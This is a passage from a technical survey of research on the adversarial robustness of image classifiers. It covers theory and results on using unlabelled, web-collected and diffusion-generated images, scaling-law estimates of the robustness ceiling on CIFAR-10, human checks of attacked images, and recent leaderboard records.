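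The result also requires α²√(d/n₀) to be large. The pseudo-label of an irrelevant input reflects only the first classifier's weights, including their noise, so averaging many such inputs reproduces some of that noise. When α is very small, the reproduced noise can be as large as the diluted signal.

Unlabelled inputs can also come from a different but related domain, such as photographs of the same objects in another style. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, analysed this case in a broader model, where inputs may be nonlinear functions of Gaussian noise and the classifier may use nonlinear features. Robust learning still needs more data than clean learning in this model. They measured the mismatch between domains as the distance each class's mean has moved, divided by the distance between the two class means in the unlabelled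 data. If this ratio is below a constant no greater than 1/4, about ε²√d log d unlabelled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Once it reaches 1/2, the robust error can be 49% or more in the worst case, because a class may have moved so far that its pseudo-labels are mostly guesses.

Some mismatch can even help. Deng and colleagues constructed a case in which shifted data gives a robust error at least as low as data from the original source, and in their simulations the error was lower. They also considered problems where the classes differ in only m of the d features. If unlabelled data from a different source has the same m informative features, a learner can use it to find them and ignore the rest. The number of labelled examples needed then grows with √m instead of √d.

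### Three parallel papers

Three other groups studied the same question independently in 2019. The closest work to that of Carmon and colleagues was *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019), which analysed almost the same self-training procedure. It proved that one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1%. The proof requires less noise, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32. At d = 10,000 that limit is about 0.31, and with so little noise the averaging classifier is already robust after one labelled example. The theorem therefore shows a real reduction in the number of labels needed only when d is much larger.

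*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a different method for the Gaussian model. The method finds the direction along which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through μ and −μ. One labelled example is then enough to tell which end of the line is the positive class. In the worked example this step is almost certain to succeed, because the labelled input lies ten standard deviations on the correct side. The paper's proof uses a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d instead of √d, though it does not show that the method needs so many.

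Both papers also give a reason that does not depend on the Gaussian model. It starts from a split much like the one behind TRADES:

robust error ≤ probability that an allowed change alters the answer + clean error

The first term does not involve the correct labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate and reduce it. Uesato and colleagues noted that this term is much larger than the second for robust networks such as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

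The inequality supports using unlabelled data, but it does not show how much the data will help or how many inputs are enough. Labels are still needed to keep the second term small.

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, considered an attacker who may shift the whole data distribution, with a limit on the average change instead of a separate limit for each input. They did not commit to one pseudo-label. For an unlabelled input, they compute the loss under attack for every possible label, written ℓ_y, and combine the results:

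(1/λ) log(average over y of exp(λℓ_y))

The parameter λ controls how heavily the learner relies on its own guesses. Suppose there are two possible labels, with losses of 0.2 and 3.0. As λ goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches 0.2, which amounts to training on the more plausible label. It gives 0.83 at λ = −1 and approaches the plain average, 1.6, as λ approaches zero. As λ goes to infinity, it approaches 3.0, which amounts to training on the less plausible label.

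Najafi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the loss under attack for new data, which holds if the labelled share of the dataset is above what they call the minimum supervision ratio. This ratio is low when the inputs reveal a lot about their labels and the model can learn the connection. When the inputs reveal little, the ratio rises towards 1 unless λ is large, and a large λ weakens the guarantee. The bound covers many more situations than the Gaussian theorems, but it does not show that unlabelled data closes a gap of a known size. Najafi and colleagues also warn that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse if the model does not suit the problem.

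A later result, from Attias, Hanneke and Mansour's *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022), does not assume a particular distribution. If the learner has as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones, robust learning can require arbitrarily fewer labels than it would without the unlabelled inputs. In ordinary learning, unlabelled data brings no such saving in the worst case, which supports Carmon and colleagues' view that robustness is a particularly good use for it.

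### Where real images differ

The Gaussian model describes photographs poorly. Averaging works in the model because each class is a single round cloud, but averaging many cat photographs produces a blur. The model also assumes equal noise in every direction, whereas pixels vary together and some patterns vary much more than others. With equal noise, the weights θ = μ are best for clean accuracy and also extremely robust, so there is no serious conflict between accuracy and robustness. In Kumano's more general model, which allows unequal noise, the conflict can persist even with unlimited data. More data may therefore fix the shortage that Schmidt and colleagues identified without recovering all the lost clean accuracy.

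The model's sizes do not match CIFAR-10's either. Carmon and colleagues' gap appears only when d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. With CIFAR-10's d = 3,072 and a budget ε below 1/2, as the model requires, n₀ would have to be far below 192, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually learn from all 50,000 training images. The theory can explain why robustness might need more data, but its formulas cannot be used to predict how many more images a network needs.

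Pseudo-labels are also riskier for a deep network than for an average. In the Gaussian model, a wrong pseudo-label only cancels one correct one. An image classifier's mistakes may instead be concentrated in particular kinds of picture, such as cats photographed outdoors, and a flexible network can learn those mistakes as rules. More unlabelled images of the same kind would then reinforce the error. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. still reported substantial gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so such mistakes did not cancel the benefit there.

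## How much did unlabelled images gain in practice?

Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images to raise the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points and their clean accuracy by about five. Their method, robust self-training, applies the self-training idea from the Gaussian model to neural networks.

### Robust self-training

The method has three steps:

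1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to each unlabelled image.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets of images, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

The first model only labels unaltered images, so it does not need to be robust, and adversarial training would make its labels less accurate. Carmon and colleagues' ordinary model, a wide residual network with 28 layers, classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the TRADES network. If the TRADES network labelled similar images instead, the share of wrong pseudo-labels would rise from about 4% to 15%.

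The final model minimises

sum over labelled images of R(x, y) + w × sum over unlabelled images of R(x̃, ỹ)

where R is the TRADES loss with β = 6 and ỹ is the pseudo-label. The weight w lets the trainer favour the labelled images, which have more accurate labels and certainly belong to one of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues set w to 0.1 by filling half of each training batch with labelled images. Because the unlabelled set was ten times as large, training went through the labelled images about 100 times and the unlabelled ones about ten times.

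*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that batches with three labelled images for every seven unlabelled ones gave 0.95 percentage points more robust accuracy than batches with equal numbers of each. Increasing the share of labelled images gradually removed the benefit of the extra data.

### Finding 500,000 images

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million pictures that researchers had gathered by entering keywords into search engines and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of the same collection, so the unlabelled images matched its style well. But most show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the keywords don't reliably describe what a picture shows.

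To find relevant images, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with 11 classes. The first ten came from CIFAR-10's labelled training images. The eleventh, "not CIFAR-10", consisted of a million random images whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The classifier was 93.8% accurate at telling CIFAR-10 images from the rest. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10's test images, which left 65.8 million candidates, and kept the 50,000 images per class that the classifier was most confident about.

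Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, and Carmon and colleagues guessed that 90–95% of the whole set was relevant. They did not tune the selection further, partly because unlabelled data in other applications would also contain irrelevant images.

In an early version of their experiments with Tiny Images, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images, and their robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher than when they also removed near-duplicates.

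### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The third column gives the lowest accuracy that Carmon and colleagues found or listed with PGD and similar attacks. The last column gives Croce and Hein's later AutoAttack scores for the same models.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2019 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
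| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet | 87.1% | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary self-training, 500,000 extra images | 96.4% | 0% | – |

Carmon and colleagues tuned their PGD attack to do the most damage to their own model, and raising the number of restarts from 5 to 20 barely changed the result. AutoAttack still lowered the model's accuracy by another three points, nearly all of them through its targeted version of Auto-PGD. TRADES lost a similar amount, so their model's lead over it shrank only from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

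The last row shows that extra images do not make a model robust without adversarial training. They raised ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 96.0% to 96.4%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' claim that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy does.

The TRADES network is deeper than the one Carmon and colleagues used, so comparing the two slightly understates the gain. They also trained their architecture on the labelled images alone, with TRADES's settings and early stopping. It reached 54.1% accuracy under their attack, 8.4 points below the model with extra data. Without early stopping, the labelled-only runs overfitted and lost robustness late in training, but the run with 500,000 extra images did not.

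*Uncovering the Limits* separately tested the gain from the same extra images, using stronger attacks. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41% with PGD training and from 51.91% to 59.45% with TRADES, while clean accuracy rose by about six points with both. The gain therefore does not depend on one training method or on a weak test.

### True labels against pseudo-labels

SVHN allows a direct test of how much the missing labels matter, because its extra images come with labels that researchers can hide. Carmon and colleagues trained on the 73,000 core images alone, then with the 531,000 extra images and pseudo-labels for them, and finally with the true labels in place of the pseudo-labels. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

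| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core and extra images, pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core and extra images, true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images added 10.7 points with pseudo-labels, compared with 11.1 points when fully labelled. This was an easy case, because the extra images are simpler than the core ones and only 1.6% of their pseudo-labels were wrong. The result shows that good labels need not come from people, but it provides little evidence of how well robust training works when many labels are wrong.

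Uesato and colleagues tested a harder case by hiding most of the labels in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They compared two ways of using the unlabelled images. The first fixes a pseudo-label for each image in advance, as Carmon and colleagues do. The second penalises any difference between the model's current predictions for an image and for its attacked version. Combining the two worked best. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

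| Dataset | Labelled images only | Unlabelled images added | Same images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Uesato and colleagues say that unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement available from labelled ones, but their figures are 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN.

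Uesato and colleagues also varied the error rate of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, the model was 6.3 points more robust than the best one trained without unlabelled images. Under ordinary training, by contrast, each extra point of error in the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. Their explanation is that a mislabelled image can still teach the model to give the same answer when the image is attacked.

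### Certified accuracy

Carmon and colleagues also tested unlabelled images with a defence that provides proofs. In stability training, the penalty in the TRADES loss compares the model's prediction for an image with its predictions for randomly noisy copies, instead of searching for the worst change:

R(x, y) = L(f(x), y) + β × average of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + noise))

The noise added to each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far larger than an 8/255 perturbation. At prediction time, randomised smoothing guarantees that the prediction stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435, so a guarantee at that distance also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255.

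At a budget of 2/255, the 500,000 extra images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. The best earlier result, from an ensemble of networks, had almost the same certified accuracy, 63.6%, but a clean accuracy of only 64.1%. This budget is a quarter of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the 63.8% is not directly comparable with the 62.5% above. On SVHN, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 65.0% with the core images alone, 69.7% with pseudo-labelled extra images and 70.0% when the extra images had their true labels.

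Some of Carmon and colleagues' lead over earlier smoothed models came from stability training. The usual method adds noise to the training images and keeps the ordinary loss. Switching a 110-layer network from this method to stability training lowered clean accuracy by about three points but raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points. The five-point gain from unlabelled images is separate, because both models in that comparison used stability training.

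### Which parts of the method mattered?

Pseudo-labels mattered more than the theory might suggest. A penalty on changing predictions needs no labels, so in principle it could use the unlabelled images without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues tried this by adapting virtual adversarial training, which encourages stable predictions on unlabelled data. With the same network and the same 500,000 images, it reached 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training. They suggest that a robust model's own predictions never become accurate enough to guide it well, whereas the ordinary model supplies good labels from the start. Uesato and colleagues similarly found that fixed pseudo-labels beat the model's current predictions on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, though the two did about equally well on SVHN.

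Stronger data augmentation did not improve robustness as new images did. Cutout gave 51.2% robust accuracy and AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of image edits, gave 47.4%, both below the 54.1% from early stopping alone. Neither improved certified accuracy, although both clearly help ordinary training.

Carmon and colleagues then varied the data:

- **Amount.** About 100,000 unlabelled images gave half the benefit of 500,000. With only 40,000, the adversarially trained model did worse than TRADES, probably because Carmon and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for a smaller set.
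- **Relevance.** They replaced part of the unlabelled set with random Tiny Images. Robustness still improved noticeably when half the images were random, and a set with 20% random images did almost as well as the original. A completely random set neither helped nor harmed adversarial training, but it made stability training worse than using no extra images.
- **Labels.** With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels instead of 50,000, robust self-training matched the best fully supervised models. With 2,000 it came within two points of them under attack.

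More images help only while they remain relevant. *Uncovering the Limits* describes new sets selected from Tiny Images with a different classifier. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The drop between 500,000 and a million is about the size of the variation between runs, so it suggests a plateau more than harm. The new set of 500,000 also beat Carmon and colleagues' set of the same size by 0.71 points, so the selection process makes some difference too.

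### A second attempt with web images

Uesato and colleagues also used Tiny Images, which they called "uncurated", together with all of CIFAR-10's labelled images. The table compares their models with TRADES under two attacks. The MultiTargeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 random starts per class.

| Extra images | Layers | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
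|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With networks of the same depth, 200,000 extra images raised accuracy by five points under the weaker attack but by less than one under the stronger. Most of the reported four-point advance over TRADES came with a network three times as deep, and Uesato and colleagues did not train a network of that depth without the extra images. Their best model scores 63.65% under the 20-step attack and Carmon and colleagues' model scores 63.1%, but under AutoAttack the scores are 56.03% and 59.53%.

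The attack used in training probably explains much of this difference. Uesato and colleagues trained against an attack that maximised the margin loss, which is the gap between the logits of the best wrong class and the correct class. In *Uncovering the Limits*, networks trained using PGD with that loss and with the usual one scored nearly the same under a weaker attack, about 61.5% with extra images. Under stronger attacks, the network trained with the margin loss fell to 55.18% and the other to 58.41%, a sign of gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues' small gain under the MultiTargeted attack is therefore weak evidence that web images help little.

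They attributed the poor result with 500,000 images to irrelevant pictures. Some classes also had too few suitable images, so they filled the gaps with duplicates. Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images helped considerably, so the problem was probably the selection of images or the training settings rather than the number of images.

### How unlabelled were the images?

The selection of the extra images relied heavily on CIFAR-10's labels, although nobody labelled the images themselves by hand. Carmon and colleagues used all 50,000 labels to train both the classifier that selected images and the model that assigned pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues filtered their "uncurated" images twice. They first kept images whose search keywords matched one of the ten classes, which left about two million, half of them under "dog". They then kept those that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 rated most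 likely to belong to the matching class. Both sets would be more accurately described as "selected by class and automatically labelled".

Carmon and colleagues' models with 2,000 or 8,000 labels learned from images that a classifier had selected using all 50,000 labels, which weakens the experiments with few labels. Selecting images this way does not make the comparison with TRADES unfair, because TRADES learned from the same 50,000 labels. Carmon and colleagues argue that a weaker selector would change little, since robust self-training tolerates some irrelevant images. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

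The selection also depended on a huge pool of unlabelled images in which the right classes were common enough to find. Uesato and colleagues name medicine as a promising application because expert labels are expensive, but for a rare disease, unlabelled scans may be as scarce as labels.

The pool is no longer available. In mid-2020, Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin and Vinay Prabhu of the start-up UnifyID found racist and misogynistic labels on thousands of pictures in Tiny Images, according to Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the collection also contained pornographic pictures, some taken without the subject's consent. Its creators, at MIT and New York University, withdrew it and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020),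 they blamed automatic collection based on nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and said that the pictures were too many and too small for people to check reliably.

CIFAR-10 remained in use because people had chosen and labelled its images separately. But researchers who honour the request cannot repeat the experiments that used the extra images, and many have since switched to generated images.

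### Labels or images: which is the bottleneck?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, blamed the pseudo-labels. Their ordinary model, trained only on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, labelled only about 73% of the remaining training images correctly. Adding unlabelled images did not improve its labels because it did not train on them.

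They replaced it with two networks that learn from labelled and unlabelled images together. Training pushes the networks to agree on the unlabelled images, so one can correct the other's mistakes. With only this training, the two would gradually become identical and repeat the same errors, so each also trains on adversarial examples made against the other, which keeps them different. This raised pseudo-label accuracy to 80–90%, depending on the number of unlabelled images, and made the final models more accurate both with and without an attack.

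This does not necessarily contradict Uesato and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy barely changes until more than 23% of labels are wrong, because Zhang, Han and colleagues started with 27% wrong and used smaller networks. Error rates are much higher on tasks with more classes. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods got more than 45% of pseudo-labels wrong when less than 10% of CIFAR-100 was labelled. As the error rate rose from 30% to around 50%, clean accuracy fell by about 30% and robustness by about 20%.

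Wu and colleagues' method, SNORD, produces better pseudo-labels with FixMatch, an existing algorithm for training ordinary classifiers from few labels. To allow for the remaining errors, it draws a label at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than always using the most likely one, and blends it with those probabilities. If the model gives an image a 70% probability of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, the image therefore counts mainly as a dog in some rounds of training. SNORD also keeps training the labelling model alongside the robust one, so the labels improve over time.

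SNORD reached 90% of fully supervised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack with less than 0.1% of CIFAR-10's labels, or about five labelled images per class. To reach the same percentage of TRADES's accuracy, it needed less than 2% of the labels on CIFAR-100 and less than 10% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the same tests, Uesato and colleagues' method scored 11.25% under AutoAttack with 0.1% of CIFAR-10's labels and 46.11% with 10%.

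The unlabelled images in these experiments were ones that people had already chosen for the dataset, with their labels hidden, so every image was relevant. In that setting, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels is the main limit when there are few labels or many classes. The ordinary model trained with all of CIFAR-10's labels is already about 96% accurate, so finding more images that belong to the ten classes is the harder problem.

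## Can generated images take the place of collected ones, and how far does scale go?

As of April 2026, the ten highest-ranked networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 8/255 had all trained on images from a generative model. The best network trained on collected extra images ranked eleventh.

A generative model learns from real images and then produces new ones of the same kind. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained several such models using only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They then applied robust self-training, as Carmon and colleagues had, but with generated images instead of pictures from the web. The best of the four generators they compared was DDPM, a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove random noise that has been added to training images. They make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing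 a little at a time.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. The table shows RobustBench's figures for one architecture, a 70-layer wide residual network. Two rows come from a 2021 paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*.

| Extra training images | Trained by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
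|---|---|---|---|
| None | *Uncovering the Limits* | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Collected | *Uncovering the Limits* | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Collected | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 1 million from DDPM | Rebuffi and colleagues | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM | Gowal and colleagues | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from EDM | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Models trained with images generated by DDPM came within half a point of those trained with collected images on accuracy under attack, but their clean accuracy was a few points lower. Models trained with EDM images did better than those trained with collected images on both measures. The training runs also differed in length and other settings, so the images don't account for all of each gap.

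### Why a generator with no new data can help

The generator is trained only on images that the classifier also trains on, so it is not obvious what it can add. Gowal and colleagues argue that robust training needs varied images that fill gaps between the originals. Ordinary augmentation, such as masking part of a picture, produces images too close to the originals.

They tested this with very poor images. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 new images from it, which look like coloured blurs. Adding these blurs still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points when they made up a fifth of each training batch, about as much as weight averaging or TRADES adds. Robustness improved with any share of blurs from 10% to 50%, but fell when they outnumbered the real images.

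Gowal and colleagues also worked out conditions under which generated images would be as good as real ones for a network with unlimited capacity and training time:

- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier, meaning a slightly altered realistic image that the classifier gets wrong.
- The generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

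The third condition is weak because it does not restrict how often the generator produces each kind of image. An unlimited network can learn the right answer around every image, however rare. A real network has limited capacity, which goes to the most common images, so the generated images should also follow the same distribution as the real ones. That would explain why blurred images help when they are a minority but do harm when they are a majority.

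No real system meets these conditions exactly. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, mislabels about 4% of test images. But the conditions suggest why generated images help. The 50,000 labelled images already contain enough information to train an accurate ordinary classifier. The generator supplies many more points at which the robust network can learn to keep that classifier's answer stable under attack.

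### Better generators

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through an Inception network, summarise each set's features by their average and spread, and compute the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the summaries are identical. Without class labels, DDPM has an FID of 3.17 and EDM has one of 1.97, although people cannot see the difference between their images.

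The difference in image quality seems to matter for training. With a 28-layer network, Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% robust accuracy using a million EDM images, almost the same as the 63.38% Gowal and colleagues reached with 100 million DDPM images. Clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher with the EDM images. However, Wang and colleagues also changed how the images were labelled and selected. They specified a class for each image they generated, so it came with a label, whereas Gowal and colleagues had to pseudo-label theirs. They also generated five million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

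More generated images make longer training worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that EDM images eliminated robust overfitting, and they trained their best networks for 2,000 epochs or more, about ten times as long as was usual without extra data. An epoch still consists of 50,000 images, mostly generated, however many are available.

On TinyImageNet, a generator trained on the same small dataset as the classifier helped only slightly. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without extra images and 23.40% with a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet. It rose to 31.30% with a million images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet is taken. Much of the larger gain must come from the extra real photographs used to train the second generator. Generated images can therefore save the person training the classifier from having to collect more data, but on harder datasets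 someone still has to collect it for the generator.

### A formula for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how much larger networks and more generated images could improve robustness. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. They used three generators at various settings to produce images at seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each network was trained on almost every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant new images.

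They then fitted several formulas to the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With the fitted constants put in, the main one is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images.

The first term is the loss from using too small a network, and the second is the loss from using too few images. Doubling N cuts the first term by about 15%, and doubling D does the same to the second. The last term, E, is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. Worse images raise E. They also lower B, because adding more images of poor quality can remove less of the loss.

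Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7. The formula gives it a loss of

0.06 + 0.07 + 0.56 ≈ 0.70

A straight line fitted to the results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, converts the loss L to accuracy and predicts about 73.6% for this network. Its measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted.

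About four-fifths of that loss is the floor. Doubling the size of both the network and the dataset would take four times the computation and lower the loss by only about 0.02, which corresponds to 1.5 points of accuracy.

The formula was more useful for deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation. It implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that earlier robust networks were too large for their data. With roughly the computation that Wang and colleagues had used for their 267-million-parameter network, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one with 79 million parameters and reached 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the larger network. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, although the generators had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

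### The ceiling near 90%

Perfect generated images would have an FID of zero. The floor would then be 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best generator had an FID of 1.65, for which the same calculation gives an accuracy ceiling of about 84%.

Getting close to either ceiling would take an enormous amount of computation. The training method used by Bartoldson and colleagues needs about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training, and their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. With 10²⁵ operations, a few thousand times as many, their formula predicts about 80% accuracy on attacked images using one of the existing generators. They estimate that people score about 90% on these images, and that matching this would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That would keep 25,000 of the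 fastest processors available in 2024 busy for about 3,000 years.

The estimate of 10³⁰ is very rough. The predicted curve is almost flat near 90%, so a small error in the floor changes the required computation by many orders of magnitude. Another of the paper's formulas, which fits the poorest images better, puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52. The same conversion gives a ceiling of about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 90%. The effect of image quality in the main formula is based on generators with FIDs between 1.65 and 6.79, so the value at an FID of zero is an extrapolation. The prediction that scaling this method will bring slow and shrinking gains is much safer than either number, though it applies only to the kind of network and training studied.

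### Do people get these images right?

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the people then classified the originals. Each answer included a confidence rating of high or low.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

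A change of 8/255 seems able to alter the correct answer for some CIFAR-10 images when the attack targets a very robust network, although much of the work on robustness assumes that it never does. Such a network responds mainly to changes that also look meaningful to people, so an attack on it has to make changes of that kind. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even the weaker attacks used in training can produce invalid images, so the network sometimes learns from wrong labels.

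The 90% figure for human accuracy is less certain than the existence of invalid images. All three raters were members of the research team. They classified only the images that had fooled the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that the raters would have got the other 7,371 right. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals, so the attack does not account for all of the ten-point shortfall. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

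Robust networks can share some mistakes with people and still classify images differently from them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 60 participants classified 1,008 generated images by choosing between the two different labels that a pair of robust ImageNet networks had given each image. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

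### The record since 2024

Wide residual networks held the CIFAR-10 record for years, and vision transformers did poorly on such a small dataset. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) blamed the transformers' poor results on a shortage of data, since transformers overfit easily. They trained transformers with TRADES on Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images.

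In one test of a medium-sized transformer, robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with CIFAR-10's own images alone, 73.56% with generated images alone and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. The real photographs added almost nothing once the generated ones were there. Larger networks and longer training both helped:

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
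| Medium transformer (ViT-B/2) | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Medium transformer (ViT-B/2) | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large transformer (ViT-L/2) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Large transformer (ViT-L/2) | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

As of late 2026, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 74.97%, apart from one higher AutoAttack score that a stronger attack later overturned. Training used 500 million images, counting repeats, as many as for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, but they came from a much smaller set and most appeared about eight times. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The result also depended on the training algorithm. With the algorithm that works for residual networks, the medium transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, though switching algorithms made almost no difference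 to a residual network.

RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard does not include this result. Its top entry is still Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%, and *VanillaBench* found no CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard from after 2024. A method called MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a trained network's internal features, appeared to beat both scores with 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered that to 73.10%, below the score of the unmodified network. The same happened on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25% while Wang and colleagues' 42.67% hardly changed. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Their networks are ordinary transformers without an added step like MeanSparse, so there is less reason to expect a similar fall, but independent tests would be useful.

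Scores on ImageNet at 4/255 are lower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used four strong networks to make its images. The best of them, the transformer Swin-L with 197 million parameters, scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images.

### Is image quality the reason?

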